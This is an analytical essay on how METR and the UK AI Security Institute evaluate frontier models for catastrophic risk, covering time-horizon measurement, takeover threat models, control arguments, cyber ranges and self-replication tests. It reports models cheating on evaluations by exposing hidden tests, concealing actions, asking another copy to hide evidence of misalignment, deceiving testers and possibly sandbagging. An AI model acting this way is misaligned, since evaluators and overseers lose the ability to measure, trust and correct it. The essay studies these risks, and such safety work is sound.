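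The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run that the paper describes, the agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who shared the student's name. Kinniment and colleagues believed the failed tasks were considerably easier than replicating in the wild, and concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of it. That seems right for those agents, which struggled even though the researchers had given them accounts for most of the tasks. But the researchers warned that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, or even about the existing ones after further fine-tuning.

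METR's preliminary report on OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, used weaker wording. METR had worked with early checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. It estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than it had projected from earlier trends. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), METR did not think the results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. This claim is only about what the results indicated, so it is easier to defend than a claim that o3 couldn't do something.

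METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts, which raised the possibility that a model would also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but thought it wouldn't necessarily show up there. It added that outsiders who test a model only after training can give limited assurances about its safety.

### The three threat models for GPT-5

For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR had three weeks, some access to the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about how the model was trained. METR considered three ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

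- **Accelerating AI research.** The condition was that GPT-5 would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. In its next report, METR made clear that the comparison was with researchers who had no AI help, and also counted anything else that set off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly improve their successors. The danger is that a company, or a thief, could end up with systems far more powerful than anyone had prepared for.
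- **Rogue replication.** The model would have to acquire the resources it needs to run independently of humans, keep them, and evade attempts to shut it down.
- **Sabotage.** The model would have to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or sabotage further AI development. A model that could do this might fake the low scores on which METR based the rest of its verdict.

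METR regards research acceleration and rogue replication as precursors to AI takeover. It tests for them because the abilities needed for takeover itself seem far off, and because it thinks a model that can do neither is unlikely to pose much takeover risk.

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI reported METR's tentative conclusions in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could meet any of the three conditions. It also thought this would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

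The tenfold speed-up is the only numerical level of concern in those conclusions, and METR didn't measure it directly. No formula converts a time horizon of two and a quarter hours into a speed-up. METR gave a more useful number three months later, saying that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what its research and replication scenarios require. If that is right, GPT-5 was far below that level, since even the top of the confidence interval for its time horizon was less than a quarter of 20 hours.

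To check for sabotage, METR used another AI model to read 789 of GPT-5's runs, and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. However, GPT-5 sometimes realised that it was in a test, and once named the exact METR task it was working on. METR admitted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but thought that GPT-5 couldn't have done so consistently and undetected without an unlikely jump in ability.

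METR was confident that there had been no such jump partly because of assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said GPT-5's abilities were in line with the computing power used to train it, and that there was no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. It also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results and no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credited this "assurance checklist" with increasing METR's confidence in its measurements.

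The assurances addressed real gaps, because an outsider with three weeks can't discover every technique for getting better results from a model, and the developer may already know one that the outsider missed. But METR might have had no way to tell if OpenAI was mistaken or left something out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it asked the company for similar answers about assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing", but said it couldn't publish the responses.

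METR also pointed out that a bad verdict on GPT-5 would have come too late to be of much use. A company can use a model internally, and a thief can steal it, well before its public release, so the best time to take precautions would have passed by the time METR received access. This is why the margin for future models mattered so much, and METR spent more of its next report on it.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the forecast for spring 2026

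In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. As a check, METR also counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks. This raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

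The schedule was tight. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft two days later. OpenAI again answered the checklist, and added that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said that it had not verified these statements and was assuming they were true. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

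METR no longer assessed sabotage as a separate threat, though it kept checking whether the model had tampered with the evidence. It had found it harder to decide what should count as sabotage inside a lab, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. METR still concluded that the overall risk of AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low, provided that progress stayed on trend. That is a broad conclusion for an evaluation that left out one of the three threats from August, and METR acknowledged that sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either of the remaining precursors.

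METR also changed how it limited its conclusions about the future. In August, it said they would cover a further improvement of a certain size, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how large the next improvement will be. In November, its conclusions covered a six-month period instead, assuming that OpenAI made no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

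To make the forecast, METR resampled its record of OpenAI's models many times. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate and starting point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR then moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the resampled forecasts exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours.

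METR then had to explain why an agent with a 20-hour horizon wouldn't be dangerous. One reason was that agents generally did better on METR's software tasks than in messier real situations. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools.

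Another reason was the time it takes to check an AI's work. If an engineer needs ten hours to write a program and an hour and a half to review the AI's version, the speed-up is less than sevenfold, even if the AI writes the program instantly. METR therefore thought a tenfold speed-up would require automating engineering almost completely, with very little human oversight, and that the agents would be too unreliable for this. It thought rogue replication would require even more reliability, because an agent would have to keep its resources while fraud investigators and the police tried to find it.

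These arguments make it plausible that 20 hours is too low to be dangerous, but they don't show where the danger begins. They also depend on the gap between tests and real work staying wide, and METR's trial used tools that were already out of date.

OpenAI's models stayed within the forecast, at least on the figures METR published in February 2026. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, recorded time horizons of 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, about half of METR's ceiling for April. Still, this growth outpaced even METR's faster estimate of the trend, a doubling every four months, which would have brought the horizon to only a little over four hours by the release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Part of the difference may be due to the tests, because METR (2026) had by then introduced a new version of its measure. It did so because most of the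 original's tasks took people eight hours or less.

Anthropic's models advanced further. According to akimakimov, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours in February, already above the upper limit it had forecast for OpenAI's models in April. In April, Donahue (2026) gave the Opus 4.6 figure as about 12 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* and predicted 16 hours for Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos. METR later estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Mythos.

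The forecast was only about OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it, but anyone who read it as a ceiling for AI in general would have been misled within three months. A measurement of "at least 16 hours" can't show that a model is below 20 hours, so by spring 2026 METR could no longer clear the strongest models the way it had cleared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

It is harder to say whether METR was right about the risk. No AI takeover happened, but probably none would have happened even if the risk had been ten times what METR thought. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, after the six months were over. The hack involved neither a tenfold speed-up of research nor agents surviving independently of OpenAI, so even a perfect verdict on those two threats would have given no warning of it.

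### Company thresholds

AI companies have their own thresholds, which don't match METR's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI describes how severe harm could come about and sets capability levels at which a model poses a real risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels to concentrate on "high" and "critical". A model that reaches "high" needs safeguards before release.

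Evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model because they assess different risks. METR found GPT-5 unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through any of the three threat models it considered, while OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and released it with extra safeguards. SecureBio had found that GPT-5 scored about 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 23% for human experts answering questions in their own specialities. METR hadn't assessed biology, so its verdict didn't conflict with OpenAI's, but someone who read only METR's might reasonably have concluded that GPT-5 was harmless.

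METR and OpenAI both assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research, and both concluded that it fell short. METR relied mainly on the time horizon. OpenAI used tests such as a set of 20 real problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, on which GPT-5 scored 2%. Because the tests were so different, the agreement is more reassuring than either result alone. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology but not in self-improvement, and did the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

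A model could also fail METR's test and pass OpenAI's. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework listed autonomous replication and sandbagging as "research categories", areas that OpenAI still understood too poorly to track formally. If the repair agent learned to keep copies of itself running against the company's wishes, METR would count this as rogue replication. OpenAI's framework had no High threshold for that ability, although the skills involved might put the agent over the High threshold for cybersecurity.

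Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter precautions at higher levels. In 2025, METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 did not pass its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy, a threshold METR hadn't chosen. METR has not always been satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR was not convinced by the company's argument for rating the risk as very low.

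A company's thresholds, unlike METR's, also commit it to act. This makes them more useful but gives the company a reason to loosen them. OpenAI had said that it would release nothing above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that its revised framework might let it release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. There is a case for the change, since holding back one of two equally dangerous models prevents less harm than holding back the only one. But the rival's release wouldn't make OpenAI's model any less capable, so an evaluator would have no reason to change its verdict.

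Outside evaluators don't check every threshold either. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objected that GPT-5.5's system card named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is consistent with this, as it lists no evaluation reports between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR did assess OpenAI as a company in that period, but not whether a particular model had crossed OpenAI's threshold. The critique also objected that the threshold refers to a "superhuman research-scientist" without saying how to recognise one. METR uses a specific number, a tenfold speed-up, though it has had to estimate this indirectly.

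### What replaces the argument from inability

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how much companies depended on their models' incompetence. Lawrence Chan of METR said labs were implicitly using low test scores to justify releases. But models were catching up with the tests. Two months after the release of a test of correcting laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on it, close to the 79% human experts achieved with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that, over the following year, companies would lose the ability to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities.

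He was right about biology. OpenAI first treated a model as High in that area that summer, with ChatGPT agent, and soon did the same with GPT-5. He was too early about autonomy, where METR still relied largely on models' inability in November. Cybersecurity also took longer. In August 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) found that GPT-5 solved none of its four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A year later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model had reached the Critical level.

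"Cannot rule out" is a very different verdict from "probably not yet capable". A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the tests are easier than causing real harm. But once a model passes them, the evaluator can no longer use them to argue that it is safe, and needs harder tests or another argument. Harder tests are worth having, but they only delay the problem if models keep improving.

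*Safety Cases* names three alternatives to arguing that a model is unable to cause harm: control, trustworthiness and deference. Control means relying on safeguards to stop a model that could cause harm. Trustworthiness means relying on evidence that the model wouldn't cause harm even if it had the chance. Deference means relying on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. An argument from deference would be hard to defend at present.

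Shlegeris compared control to bank security. A bank assumes that some of its tellers are dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. To test a model's safeguards, a red team works out how the model might defeat them, for instance by behaving well until the tests are over. The evaluator then checks whether the model could carry out the plan. Everyone agrees that the repair agent can start a copy of itself, so the evaluator would try to start one without the monitor noticing.

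*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a control argument with three claims: the system can't use its dangerous abilities under the current restrictions, nobody will modify it so that it can, and nobody will steal it. The argument fails if any of these is false. A thief who copied the repair agent, for example, would get it without the company's monitor. An inability argument doesn't have this weakness, and Kinniment and colleagues designed their 2023 threshold to hold even if the model were stolen. An evaluator who accepts a control argument therefore has to judge the company's security and staff as well as its model, which is a good reason for METR to have moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies.

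The same paper groups training a model to refuse dangerous requests with the model being unable to carry them out. That seems a mistake, because a model that refuses may still have the ability, and the researchers in 2023 usually got past a refusal by changing a single sentence. Refusals are evidence of how a model tends to behave, which evaluators can use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs, half the rate for o3. But the model also regularly thought about the purpose of the tests, so Apollo had trouble telling whether it was honest or trying to pass.

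METR now assesses alignment and control together, along with the speed of AI research. It currently proposes to assess alignment by studying incidents inside the AI company and asking whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. For control, it asks whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without being caught. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

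Chan told Transformer in 2025 that the field was "not at all" ready to depend on tests of safeguards. Evaluators have done much more of this testing since then, but their conclusions can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A company may switch off a monitor, give its agents new permissions or discover an incident it had missed. METR had to write two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, one for the report as of 11 February 2026 and another for a revision it received on 3 March. METR (2026) said it would update the review again if the version Anthropic published contained changes that materially affected METR's opinion.

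## Measuring the distance with task length, simulated attacks and replication tests

Evaluators need a way to measure how far a model is from being dangerous. METR mainly uses the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that more closely resemble the events people fear. It counts how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, and it tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

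### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from about a second to 16 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

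METR now runs an agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that goes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits the curve to the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. Let p be the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h the 50% horizon, and b the slope. Then:

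p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. The slope b determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Two published numbers are enough to work out b. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and, as The Decoder reported, 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success fall from 4:1 at 27 minutes to 1:1 at 289 minutes, so their natural logarithm falls by 1.386 over 3.42 doublings of task length. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41, which means that each doubling cuts the odds of success by a third.

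An 8-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of completing it. A 40-hour task, a person's working week, is 3.05 doublings longer than 289 minutes, and the chance is about 22%.

These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, and a model's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of the same length. METR's example is GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

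Actual success rates also don't always fall as tasks get longer. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that the model completed only a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The fitted logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it averages out this rise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

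The curve is least trustworthy at its ends. If the slope held up to 99% reliability, Opus 4.5 would reach that level only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure probably reflects a few odd failures on short tasks more than anything general about the model. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 22% figure for a working week is also an extrapolation, since only 14 of the 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

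### What a time horizon reveals about danger

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can manage by how long they take people. A five-hour horizon is often misread to mean that the model can work alone for five hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

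Whether a 22% chance of success on a week-long task is alarming depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the repair agent from the earlier example is trying to break into another machine, and nobody notices failed attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would have about a 71% chance of getting in at least once in five tries. They usually aren't independent, since a model that lacks the necessary idea will fail every time. If the agent is instead trying to hide from a security team, 22% is poor odds, because one failure may end the operation.

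METR's tasks resemble the first case more than the second, because a single mistake causes failure in very few of them. The curve shows this. Suppose the repair agent had to complete five eight-hour stages, and any failure ended the operation. With a 43% chance at each stage, it would finish about 1.4% of the time, while the curve gives 22% for a single 40-hour task. An agent can often notice an error and go back during one of METR's long tasks, but it may not be able to while evading its owners.

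The horizon also reveals nothing about propensity, however long it is.

### From five hours to the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a 228-task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, but most of the changes in the results came from the new tasks and from chance.

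| Model | Original suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In August, METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous, based on a time horizon of two and a quarter hours. In January, the same model had a horizon of more than three and a half hours on the new suite. METR's judgment had enough margin to hold despite the difference, but a judgment with a margin of 50% would not have held.

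The new suite also shows faster growth since 2024, with horizons doubling every 89 days, compared with 109 on the original suite. Measured from 2019, horizons doubled about every seven months on either suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so measure a slightly different trend.

Long tasks are the hardest part of the suite to get right. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. These tasks matter most for the strongest models. To place a model's 50% point well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, and by January the latest models were failing relatively few.

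METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, probably because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March. In May, METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Timothy B. Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

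On 20 November, METR released another version. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described abilities that were growing quickly while getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

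### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Between those two updates, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three different time horizons, none of which it trusted because the model had cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

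METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which puts Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

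Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can make a model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the instructions might have changed the first estimate even if Sol's ability stayed the same.

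The choice of scoring rule mattered much less for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success and dropping some faulty tasks only about doubled the horizon, and both figures were well below 20 hours. For Sol, the choice changed the result more than twentyfold, and even the standard estimate's interval reached 40 hours. METR therefore could not argue, as it had in November 2025, that the model was safely below 20 hours.

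METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

That verdict was probably right, but the evidence for it was weaker than for GPT-5. A finding that a model is no better than its rivals is reassuring only if the rivals are known to fall short, and METR couldn't accurately measure the strongest of them, Claude Mythos, either. The decisive scores also came from OpenAI, which again had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR said it had changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. Later evidence gives the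 verdict some support. In November, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year before, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that human researchers remained in control and got most of the benefit by using models as assistants. If the newer models at Anthropic had not fully automated research by then, Sol probably couldn't have done so in June.

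METR had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model concealed what it had done. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

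This argument is reasonable as evidence of OpenAI's openness but weaker as evidence that it can catch everything, because the incidents it detected don't show what it missed. In some of those incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, and METR noticed that the model reasoned a lot about being in an evaluation. METR acknowledged that it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

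### Witkin's critique and METR's own caveats

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the benchmark. He objects to both the tasks in the original suite and the people METR timed on them.

METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. A program scores every answer, no other agents compete or cooperate with the model, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR listed these differences itself and also scored its longer tasks for "messiness". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of those tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have considered making this its main result.

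He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the tasks that take a person between a minute and five hours come from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's suite. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Later models have had more chance to train on such material, which could inflate the growth rate as well as the horizons.

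Witkin criticizes the human completion times most strongly. The HCAST researchers recruited participants mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and he calculates that METR got around three successful human attempts per task. METR also paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly, though it offered sizeable bonuses for finishing quickly, which must have offset this at least partly. The new suite has since made the problem worse for long tasks, most of which have no measured human time.

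METR concedes several of these points. It says its task times are probably too long for an expert who already knows a project, because its contractors start each task without that background. It compares them to new hires or freelancers, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

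Errors in the human completion times affect METR's doubling time less than its horizons. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

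William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the trend over that period probably overstates their improvement. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, which is reassuring about the more recent growth.

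METR's defenders often point out that other benchmarks show the same exponential growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though with very different horizons. Witkin replied, in a comment carried by Transformer, that those benchmarks share many of METR's faults and that many of their human times are annotators' guesses. METR itself described much of that data as less robust, which lends his criticism some support. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks lay in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, even inadvertently. A reply to that post argued that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of results rather than any one model's score. That seems right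 for tasks of this kind, since Opus 4.5 can clearly do far longer programming tasks than GPT-4 could, even if its exact horizon is uncertain.

Applying the numbers to ordinary work is much harder to defend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks on real research than the benchmark suggests. He says the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

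Even within METR's own tests, agents' performance varies greatly with the kind of task. On MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR says current agents can do this with programs that would take a person weeks. They do well on tasks where they can easily check their progress, which also include optimising code and looking for security holes. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

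Witkin's objections therefore mostly weaken alarming conclusions drawn from the chart. If METR's tasks are too tidy, its human times too long and some answers already public, models are less capable in the real world than their horizons suggest. These faults don't weaken, and may strengthen, an evaluator's argument that a model with a two-hour horizon is too weak to run an AI laboratory or survive on the internet. They also mean that a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model could do either, because both take judgement and stealth, which the suite hardly tests.

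Hacking is an exception. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is closer to the kind of task that agents do best.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI tests how well models can hack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

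Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Counting steps, rather than only complete takeovers, distinguishes a model that always stops at the first step from one that always stops at the thirtieth. Mythos Preview also completed 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, smaller puzzles in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025.

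AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the model's rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, no model had done that before, including the earlier version of Mythos. AISI concluded that its estimate of what frontier AI can do can change noticeably with later versions of one model. An evaluator's published score can therefore be out of date before the company announces anything new.

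The range resembles a real attack much more closely than a programming task does. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported AISI's caveat that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the model did not have to avoid detection.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of going wrong and any failure ends the attack, a model that finishes 30% of the time fails at about 4% of the steps it tries, and one that finishes 60% of the time fails at fewer than 2%. A small gain in reliability at each step therefore doubles the number of takeovers. If a security team also had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each step, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only about 19% of the time, and the better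 model's success rate would fall from 60% to roughly 12%.

Real steps aren't equally hard, and an intruder can sometimes recover from a setback, so these figures are only an illustration. A model that knew about the security team might also behave more quietly, which would help it but take longer. AISI can't estimate the effect from a range without defenders, and it is building harder tests with active defences. Its current results support the conclusion that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a poorly defended company network by itself. That is dangerous, given how many such networks there are, but it doesn't show that the model could beat an AI company's own security staff.

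### Tests of the skills needed for self-replication

AISI breaks self-replication into parts, such as getting computing power, and tests each one separately. Its benchmark for these skills, RepliBench, runs in a sealed environment and, where possible, uses simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

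A model can succeed at 60% of the component tasks and still have almost no chance of completing the whole. Suppose replication needs five skills, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but only 5% of the time at the fifth, which is keeping its access to a rented server. Its average score is 73%, but if it has to use all five skills in a row with one try at each, it will succeed about 3% of the time. The weakest skill is therefore more informative than the average score.

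Joining the parts also creates work that no single test includes. The repair agent might be able to open an account, rent a server and install a copy of itself when a tester sets each task separately. Outside the test, it would have to decide to do them in the right order, remember which account paid for which server, and notice when a payment had failed. It would also face people with reasons to stop it, such as staff at a cloud provider who might call to check an identity document or close the account after a complaint from the bank, which a simulated provider doesn't do. AISI said that several of the skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

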